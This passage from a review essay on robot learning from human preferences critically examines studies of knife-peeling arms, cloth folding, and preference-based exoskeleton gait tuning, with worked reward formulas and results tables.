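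This result supports using separate scores, but not necessarily scores from people. A program can record which peg the robot used and count the steps, and a policy could learn from those two measurements without human comparisons.

The averaged version of FPL's reward also did badly when the objects had to be rearranged, even though it used the same kind of reward model. It trained the policy by giving better recordings more weight instead of attaching scores to them. The result shows that a robot can perform poorly even when its learned reward is good, but since both the averaging and the training method changed, it doesn't show which of them caused the poor performance.

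None of the baselines, real or simulated, used a dense hand-engineered reward. This is understandable for the real arm, which had only camera images and joint readings. In simulation, however, the policies received exact measurements, so an engineer could have written a formula that rewarded the correct order, the correct box and a low drop. FPL beat success labels, imitation and overall comparisons, but its experiments do not show whether it would beat hand-engineered rewards.

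### One expert's ratings of a peeled apple

Lin and colleagues taught a seven-joint Kinova arm fitted with a knife to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. Peeling is difficult because the blade must follow a curved surface with the right force. It loses the skin if it cuts too shallowly, and removes flesh or gets stuck if it cuts too deeply. Peels also vary in quality, so a yes-or-no success label omits much of what a cook would notice.

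In the first of two training stages, a person steers the arm through single knife strokes: 50 on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. A diffusion policy, a network that turns random numbers into a movement through repeated small refinements, learns to copy these strokes. Its inputs are images from two cameras on the wrist, joint angles, and force and torque readings at the knife. The software that drives the motors lets the arm give way when the produce pushes back.

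The second stage improves this base policy with the expert's labels. Every half-second, the expert classifies the thickness of the peel into one of six categories, such as "nominal" or "excessive". The expert also rates the whole stroke from 0 to 9, without comparing it to other strokes.

Lin and colleagues then convert the labels to rewards between 0 and 1 with tables that they set by hand, and combine them:

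reward = α × (thickness reward) + (1 − α) × (overall reward)

The weight α on the thickness reward is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes, and the expert's rating gets the remaining weight. Suppose the expert rates a stroke 9, which gives a rating reward of 1, but the peel is slightly too thick. On an apple, the thickness reward is 0.8, so the total reward is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.83. On a potato, the thickness reward for the same category is only 0.5, so the total is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.63. If the thickness reward is below 0.1, it becomes the whole reward, so a good overall rating can't offset an excessively thick cut.

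The reward in *How to Peel with a Knife* is close to a hand-engineered one, with a person in place of a sensor. The researchers chose the terms, their values and their weights, just as an engineer does for a walking robot. Even the overall ratings follow a written scale, on which 9 means "long, thin" and 4 means "short, thick". According to the project page, the ratings also capture smooth surfaces and continuous motion, which are harder to measure. But the paper attributes the reward model's accuracy partly to the fact that the labels depend on concrete factors such as length and thickness. Better cameras might measure many of these factors automatically.

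The reward model learns to predict the combined reward at each step. On recordings that Lin and colleagues held out from training, it ranked more than 90% of pairs the same way the expert did. Most of its errors were on strokes that the expert also found ambiguous. The study used only one expert, so it can't show whether other cooks would agree.

Finally, a second network learns to correct the base policy's movements:

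movement = base policy's movement + correction

Training changes only the correction, not the base policy, and gives more weight to steps with a higher predicted reward. For example, if the base policy pushes the knife slightly too deep, the correction can lift it a little without changing the rest of the stroke. As in FPL, the robot learns from graded recordings. Learning from the robot's own practice remains future work.

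### Five apples per method

The table gives success rates and average ratings on the 0-to-9 scale, with five attempts per method on each kind of produce.

| Training | Apple, success | Apple, rating | Potato, success | Potato, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Correction from thickness labels | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Correction from overall ratings | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
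| Correction from both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

The rise from 60% to 100% on apples is a rise from three successes to five, with five attempts per policy. The 95% confidence interval is 23% to 88% for three out of five and 57% to 100% for five out of five. If the policies were equally good and two of the ten attempts failed, there would be a 22% chance that both failures came from the base policy. The higher ratings are better evidence of improvement, although they use the same scale that supplied part of the reward.

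The case for combining the two kinds of label is stronger. Overall ratings alone led to no successes on apples, while combining them with thickness labels led to five, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Neither kind of label improved the base policy on its own. The thickness labels show where in a stroke the knife cut badly, and the overall rating includes results such as the length of the peel.

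Few ways of using the labels helped. Lin and colleagues tried ten other designs, some of which used binary rewards, gave one reward for a whole stroke, or kept only the best steps. None had a higher success rate than the base policy on either apples or potatoes. Lin and colleagues explain that apples have slippery, curved skin and a narrow range of acceptable thickness, so a small error ruins the stroke. The results also suggest that the method is fragile. If similar trials guided the choice of the final design, its perfect scores may be partly due to selection.

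The choice of sensors affected results about as much as the labels did. On potatoes, the base policy succeeded in four of five attempts with greyscale images and in none with colour images.

The closest thing to a hand-engineered alternative was a planner that used a 3D camera image to calculate a path along the surface of the produce. It could peel when a person corrected the knife's angle, but failed easily without that help. Because the planner is a hand-written controller, comparing against it doesn't test a hand-engineered reward. The thickness labels alone are closer to such a reward, but a person still had to provide the measurements.

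The success rates reported for unfamiliar produce have also dropped, from above 90% on the project page to 50% for zucchini, 80% for daikon radish and 90% for pear in the revised paper.

### Starting from a robot that can nearly do the job

Both studies asked people to judge behaviour that already resembled the task. Robots trained by imitation laid the table fairly well and peeled three apples out of five. They did much worse on the toast and shorts tasks, but annotators could still compare those attempts meaningfully. Starting from imitation avoids the worst part of the 2017 method, in which the robot has to produce clips of random movement for people to judge.

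The base policy is also easy to damage. When Lin and colleagues adjusted it directly, without a separate correction, it failed on every apple and on three of five potatoes. A peeling policy they trained from scratch with the same learned reward never succeeded.

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) also found, in simulation, that adjusting a policy to human preferences can make it worse at its task. They started with policies that could already push a T-shaped block or stack two blocks. For each preference, such as keeping the arm out of a forbidden area, one person compared 1,024 pairs of single moments. The adjusted policies followed the preferences, but training needed a penalty for straying from the original policy. When the penalty was too small, the block-pushing policy lost much of its skill. Even in the main test, its success rate fell from 98% to 90%, partly because it had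 to take a longer route.

In *FDPP*, stacking success rose from 88% to 92% with one preference and to 96% with the other. The preferences were for blocks with closer centres and better-matched angles, both of which a simulator measures exactly. *FDPP* therefore shows how to adjust a policy, but not that the adjustment required human labels.

### Who weighs the parts

Asking people to judge each quality separately makes each answer clearer but doesn't show how much each quality matters. Suppose a robot can lay a table in 60 seconds with an occasional bang, or in 90 seconds almost silently. Separate labels would show that the first attempt is faster and the second more careful, but not whether the care is worth the extra 30 seconds, which an overall comparison would reveal.

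In FPL, the operator decides how to balance the qualities by requesting a score for each. Requesting high scores for all of them works well when they are compatible, as speed and the choice of peg are. When they conflict, the requested scores may describe behaviour that no recording resembles, and the operator has to compromise. In the peeling study, the researchers set the balance in advance through α and the reward tables. Both methods therefore give part of the work back to a designer, including the choice of weights that comparisons were meant to avoid.

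Neither study combined the two kinds of question, but a project could. Separate judgements of speed and care would teach the robot to recognise each. A few overall comparisons between good attempts should then be enough to set the balance between them, as with the weights of a walking reward.

### A smaller gain with cloth

*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) compared several preference methods with imitation on real robots. One arm folded trousers, and two arms together folded sleeves and T-shirts. There were three ways to fold each garment. For each way, people supplied 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold and 60 of an unwanted one. The preference methods used both sets and started from a policy trained on a third way of folding. The imitation policy was first trained on a separate folding task, then learned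 only from the wanted set.

The score is the share of correct grasps and placements, from 0 to 1. Each average below combines a method's nine published results, with ten attempts per result.

| Method | How it uses the unwanted demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Doesn't use them | 0.56 |
| DPO | Contrasts pairs of wanted and unwanted | 0.55 |
| RPO | Contrasts many pairs, with similar ones counting for more | 0.61 |
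| KTO | Labels each demonstration good or bad | 0.66 |
| RKO (the new method) | Labels each one, with similar ones counting for more | 0.69 |

RKO beat imitation on all nine folds, usually by a modest amount. The scores varied widely between attempts, so Moletta and colleagues also estimated the probability that RKO was better than imitation at reaching a score of 0.75. They put it at 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves, which is encouraging but far from conclusive. The plain pairwise method did no better than imitation.

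These results support starting from an existing policy and using bad examples as well as good ones. They offer less support for comparing pairs, since labels on single demonstrations worked at least as well. The study also didn't measure fine differences in quality. The researchers chose which fold counted as preferred, and the score was based on whether the robot followed that choice, not whether the trousers looked neat. The study can't confirm or refute the large gain from separate judgements, because none of its methods divided a preference into parts.

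An earlier study, *DeformPAM* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2024), drew more directly on human judgements of quality. It trained a reward model on human preference data and used the model to select among an imitation policy's actions. The paper reports that this method did three real tasks with deformable objects better and faster than its baselines. Here too, human preferences refined a policy that demonstrations had already made useful.

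*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds a preference-based correction to learning with human interventions. It compares the result with HIL-SERL, a more demanding baseline, on five real tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations each. Average training time fell from 80.7 minutes with HIL-SERL to 63.0 with the correction. The paper measured success, training time and the amount of human intervention, so it doesn't show whether the robot worked more neatly or gently.

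### Blind judgements of the finished work

Neither FPL nor the peeling study reports a test in which outsiders judged the trained robots without knowing how the robots had learned. Such a test can be small. For *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), six raters compared videos of two policies in 20 scenes for each of two tasks, one of them pushing an object. The videos appeared in random left-right order, with no indication of which policy each showed. All six raters preferred the same policy on both tasks, and the results showed no bias towards either side of the screen.

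The raters agreed only moderately on individual pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 for one task and 0.37 for the other, so several raters can reach a clear verdict on which robot is better even when they often disagree about a particular pair. Comparing two methods on the toast or apple task would take 120 judgements if six raters each judged 20 pairs of videos. That is fewer than the number of pairs FPL needed for training on any of its four real tasks. One of the two robots could have learned from a reward that an engineer wrote and tuned in the same number of hours as the annotators worked.

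## Fitting a robot to the person who uses it

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears to walk or lift, and its motors push directly on the body. Only the wearer can judge whether it is comfortable, unlike a plate of toast, which viewers can judge from a video. Because the wearer's preference is part of the goal, it is easy to defend the premise that the desired behaviour is hard to write as a formula.

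Comfort is what the wearer feels. If an engineer's comfort formula, based on joint speeds and contact forces, scores one gait above another but the wearer finds the second more comfortable, the formula is wrong. It may still predict comfort well enough to be useful, but engineers have to check it against what wearers report.

Energy use, an obvious candidate for such a formula, can fail completely as a measure of what the wearer prefers. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, worked with the Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints for people who have difficulty walking. They found that they could not infer wearers' preferences from how much energy they used, because the device does the walking and the wearer doesn't have to make an effort.

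### Finding a setting from a few trials

Tucker and colleagues used a method called CoSpar to find the step length that a particular person liked best. Engineers had already computed a library of stable gaits, so the software only had to search the library and did not train a policy. CoSpar repeats four steps.

1. The wearer walks with one setting and then another, and says which felt better or that there was no difference.
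2. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model of an unknown curve, updates its estimate of how much the person likes each setting. It assumes that people like similar settings about equally, so each answer also affects the estimates for settings they haven't tried.
3. The software draws a random curve from those that fit the answers so far, and picks the setting where that curve is highest. This usually leads to a promising setting and sometimes to an uncertain one.
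4. The wearer tries the new setting and compares it with the previous one.

The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step, and the software records the suggested setting as better than the current one.

Suppose the step length can be anything from 8 to 18 centimetres, and the model gives two settings that are d centimetres apart a similarity of

k(d) = exp(−d² / 18)

Settings 2 centimetres apart then have a similarity of 0.80, and settings 8 centimetres apart 0.03. The estimated liking starts at 0 everywhere. The wearer tries 10 centimetres, then 14, and prefers 14. If the Bradley-Terry formula links liking to choices, the best estimate for a step length x becomes

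liking(x) = 0.39 × [k(x − 14) − k(x − 10)]

The factor 0.39 balances the answer against the starting estimate of 0. One answer is weak evidence, and the fitted curve gives only a 61% chance that the wearer would choose 14 over 10 again. The uncertainty has hardly changed, so the software may well try 18 next. If the wearer prefers 14 to 18 as well, the estimate becomes

liking(x) = 0.37 × [2k(x − 14) − k(x − 10) − k(x − 18)]

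| Step length | After two trials (14 beat 10) | After three trials (14 also beat 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| 10 cm | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 12 cm | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 14 cm | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 16 cm | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 18 cm | 0.15 | −0.08 |

After two trials, 16 centimetres has the highest estimate in the table, although the wearer hasn't tried it. Its estimate is high because it is close to the setting that won and far from the one that lost. After the third trial, the highest estimate moves back to 14 centimetres.

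In the real experiment, three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with a choice of 15 step lengths. Each then walked with three of these lengths, one the model rated high, one middling and one low, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked the lengths as the model predicted, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening by guesswork.

### Six numbers at once

A gait with six adjustable parameters, each with ten possible values, has a million combinations, too many for CoSpar to update after every trial. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with LineCoSpar in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. In each round, LineCoSpar considers only the combinations that the person has already tried or suggested and those on a random line through the current favourite.

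Six able-bodied people used it on the Atalante to tune the length, duration, width and height of their steps and two pelvis angles. Each person completed 30 trials in about an hour, then compared the resulting gait with four random ones without knowing that the test had begun. They chose the tuned gait in 20 of 24 comparisons. Four people chose it every time, one chose it three times and one chose it only once.

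The researchers also looked for a formula that would explain these choices. One measure favours gaits that keep the body's centre of mass close to the point where the foot presses on the ground. It predicted every choice of one wearer. An opposing measure, which favours more dynamic walking, predicted only 12.5% of that person's choices but every choice of another wearer. Tucker and colleagues conclude that probably no single measure fits everyone. They also write that the dynamic measure captures the preferences of five of the six wearers, but their table shows that it predicted 50% or less of the choices for three of them. These percentages are rough because each person made so few choices. The results are evidence against a universal comfort formula, but a different simple formula might still explain each wearer's choices.

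### Hip and ankle exoskeletons

The Atalante moves the whole leg, while lighter exoskeletons add a push to a person's own walking. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six numbers that set the strength and timing of a hip exoskeleton's push. Their software also uses a Gaussian process, but picks settings by estimating how much the person will like each one and adding a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the person gives more answers. Most of the settings the software considers come from the region the person has liked so far.

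Five able-bodied people each made 20 comparisons per session, and a session took about 21 minutes including a short test. In the tests, they chose the optimised setting over a random one 90.7% of the time. They chose it less often when the two settings were similar, as expected if they were responding to a real difference in feel.

Wearers can also tune the device themselves. In a study by Kim Ingraham, David Remy and Elliott Rouse, people adjusted the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's push without seeing the values. The study had 24 participants in two groups of 12, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings* (2022). *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that those participants reliably identified their preferred setting by feel. In the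 2026 paper's own experiment, 11 participants used a thumbstick to adjust four timings on a hip exoskeleton, which took 10.9 minutes on average.

| Study | Device | People | Numbers tuned | Feedback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | Atalante | 3 | 1 | 20 trials | Blind rankings matched the model |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | Atalante | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | Beat random gaits in 20 of 24 comparisons |
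| Ingraham and colleagues | Ankle | 24 | 2 | Self-tuning, about 26 settings at first | People reliably identified their preference |
| Liu and colleagues | Hip | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons | Beat random settings 90.7% of the time |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Hip | 11 | 4 | Self-tuning, typically about 30 settings | 16.6% less energy than with the motors inactive |

The study of expressive quadruped walks did not include self-tuning. Self-tuning needs no model of preferences, and it worked quickly when there were four numbers to set. But people search unsystematically. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, 97.5% of adjustments changed only one timing, and some participants explored in only one direction from the starting value. Someone who changes one number at a time can miss a good combination, so software that chooses the comparisons should help more when there are more numbers to set and they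 interact. The table can't show this, because the devices and tasks differ.

An earlier ankle study by Lee and colleagues combined the two sources of help. Its software recommended pairs of settings, and the wearer compared them, switching back and forth as often as needed. Liu and colleagues list it as needing 50 rounds to tune four numbers, plus preference data from other people to train the model beforehand.

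### Weak baselines and practice effects

A random setting is easy to beat. A manufacturer would probably ship a device with a sensible default, such as the average of earlier users' favourites, which might also beat a random setting most of the time. Neither LineCoSpar's test nor Liu and colleagues' test included such a default. The tests show that people's answers led the software to a good region of settings, but not how much a person gains from having their own setting instead of the default.

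That gain may be small at first. *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025), a pilot study, compared standard, random and personalised gaits in a rigid exoskeleton and reported minimal differences in how unimpaired users rated them for enjoyment, comfort and naturalness. The personalised gaits came from body measurements and walking speed, not from preferences, so the result doesn't contradict the studies above. But participants generally rated the last gait they tried as more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever gait it was.

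If walking in the device feels better with practice, any method that compares each trial with the one before unfairly favours the newer setting. Letting people return to the earlier setting before answering reduces this bias, and LineCoSpar's participants could repeat gaits. People can also keep improving for longer than a tuning session lasts. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before further training stopped producing significant energy savings. The setting a person prefers in the first hour may therefore not be the one they prefer after more practice.

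Even a preferred setting can have drawbacks. Schäfer and colleagues asked participants how much control they felt they had over their own movement. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 with the motors inactive and 0.49 with the assistance they had chosen.

### Users with paralysis

The participants in all these studies could walk without help, while the Atalante is for people who can't. Researchers have since used preference-based tuning to find gaits for two people with motor complete paraplegia, who have no voluntary movement in their legs. This shows that the procedure is feasible in a clinic, but two people are too few to show that it finds better gaits than an experienced therapist would choose.

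Tests on able-bodied people may also be a poor substitute for tests on people with paraplegia. A person with little feeling in their legs has to judge a gait by other signs, such as balance and upper-body motion. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences from their able-bodied participants.

### Preferred settings and energy use

The usual alternative to asking the wearer is to measure the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their breath and calculate how much energy their body is using. This requires a mask, and the body responds slowly to a new setting. Liu and colleagues had people walk for five minutes in each condition and averaged the measurements from the last three minutes. At that rate, measuring 20 settings would take 100 minutes, nearly five times as long as one of their preference sessions.

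Faster methods estimate metabolic cost from shorter walks or from body movement. Schäfer and colleagues compare their self-tuning with one earlier study that optimised two settings for metabolic cost. Self-tuning four settings took a quarter of the time. However, the earlier study had no rule for stopping early, and its settings stabilised in only about twice the time that self-tuning took.

The settings that people preferred saved energy. Schäfer and colleagues measured a 16.6% reduction compared with wearing the device with its motors inactive. They estimate a smaller saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing the device, because carrying it takes effort. Liu and colleagues reported savings of 14.5% to 15.4% compared with the device switched off, and 8.6% to 13.0% compared with no device. Only two or three people took part in their tests of energy use.

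Preferred settings are probably not the most efficient ones. Schäfer and colleagues cite research suggesting that a hip exoskeleton with the same peak torque could cut the wearer's energy use by 20% to 25% compared with not wearing it. Their participants' average preferred timings also differed from the energy-saving timings in three earlier studies by 0.7% to 11.6% of a stride. But those studies used different devices and different people, most of whom had more practice. To measure the gap, researchers would have to find each person's preferred and most efficient settings on the same device.

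Schäfer and colleagues measured how energy use changed when they moved the timings away from each participant's favourite. They shifted one timing at a time, by 4% and 8% of a stride earlier and later, and found no significant change. The measurements are noisy, and changing several timings at once might have had a larger effect. Within that range, however, a person seems able to choose by comfort without using much more energy.

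When comfort and saving energy do conflict, the right choice depends on what the device is for. A hiker might accept a less comfortable push in order to go further. A patient relearning to walk may need to work harder than they would like, in which case neither the most comfortable setting nor the one that saves the most energy is right.

The same issue arises with prostheses, where one adjustable setting may be the stiffness of an artificial ankle. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* points out that nobody knows how preferred settings relate to standard clinical measures, such as a timed 10-metre walk, or whether people prefer what is good for them in the long term. Patients don't put comfort above everything. In a survey about ankle exoskeletons for people who have trouble lifting the front of the foot, 82% of patients named comfort as a concern, but 57% ranked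 effectiveness as the most important quality, compared with 13% for comfort (*Patient and clinician perceptions, expectations, and usability of ankle exoskeletons*).

A wearer's comparisons are the best evidence of comfort, but they can't establish whether the device works as intended. A clinic could use walking tests to decide which settings are acceptable and let the patient choose among them.

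### A new favourite for every walking speed

Liu and colleagues ran separate sessions at three treadmill speeds and found that people preferred a stronger push when walking faster. At 21 minutes per session, three speeds take about an hour, and tuning for slopes or heavy bags would add more time.

Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, try to reduce this burden by using answers at one speed to estimate preferences at similar speeds. Their Gaussian process takes the walking speed or load as an input, along with the device's settings. They tested it on recorded preferences from nine healthy adults, who had used ankle exoskeletons at different speeds and elbow exoskeletons with different loads and levels of fatigue.

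With five trials per condition, sharing information across conditions gave estimates for the ankle that had a correlation of 0.72 with estimates from all the data, compared with 0.64 when the software treated each condition separately. For the elbow, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.53. Sharing reached these correlations with about 37% fewer trials for the ankle and 17% fewer for the elbow than separate learning would have needed. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing made the estimates worse. The researchers haven't yet shown that the method helps while a person is actually tuning a device.

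### Judging a robot from the outside

Researchers have used the same approach on walking robots that nobody wears. *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) tuned controller gains, which set how strongly a robot corrects its errors. An operator watched the robot and stated preferences, and the method repeatedly found gains that let two real robots, AMBER and Cassie, walk stably. In *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (2020), an operator's comparisons guided the software that generates the gaits. A real robot walked robustly even though the software's model of it left out the springs in its legs.

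These results are useful to engineers because tuning gains by hand takes expertise and patience. But a program could search for good gains by measuring falls, energy use and tracking errors, since the goal here isn't to please the operator.

Feeding and handover robots fall between exoskeletons and walking robots because sensors can detect whether the food reached the mouth or the bottle changed hands, but the person receiving it has to judge whether the movement felt rushed or alarming. The industrial arm that learned to hand over bottles used such judgements, whereas the simulated feeding experiments used synthetic labellers, so no person judged how the movement felt.

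An engineer could program a safe feeding movement and let the person tune its speed and the angle of the spoon. If the person compared each mouthful with the last, a meal of 30 mouthfuls would give 29 comparisons, about as many as LineCoSpar needed to tune six parameters. But the person would have to answer while trying to eat, which is a reason to ask few questions.

### Whether tuning counts as robot learning

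Broadly defined, robot learning from preferences includes these studies. A gait with six adjustable numbers is a very small policy, so searching for the best six numbers is searching for a policy. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes its model as a reward function for the individual user, which it updates in real time. The studies also use physical machines and answers from the people who use them, which most research on preference-based reinforcement learning lacks. Maegan Tucker argues in a research summary that people have a natural sense of good behaviour that numbers can't capture.

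On a narrower view, the difficult learning has already been done, or engineers have made it unnecessary. An optimiser generates the Atalante's gaits by minimising a hand-written cost function while keeping the walk stable, and preferences only select among the results. The preference model also rates only settings, so it can estimate how much someone would like a 14-centimetre step but can't determine what the robot should do when the wearer stumbles. A reward function like the one used for the drone or the toast-plating arm scores the behaviour itself, so it can teach a robot movements that no engineer programmed.

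These studies support the narrower view. They show that a wearer's answers can replace a formula for comfort, and that 20 or 30 trials may be enough when there are only a few numbers to set. They don't show that the same answers could train a policy from scratch. So few trials can be enough because an engineered controller makes every setting walkable from the start, which also protects the wearer from the falls an untrained robot would have.

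Keeping that controller makes regulatory requirements easier to meet. Kim and colleagues note that in the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A separate learned policy for each patient would make this work much harder. If only six settings vary between patients, each within fixed limits, a manufacturer can at least begin by testing the 64 combinations of extreme values, and every patient's preferred settings will lie within the range those combinations span.
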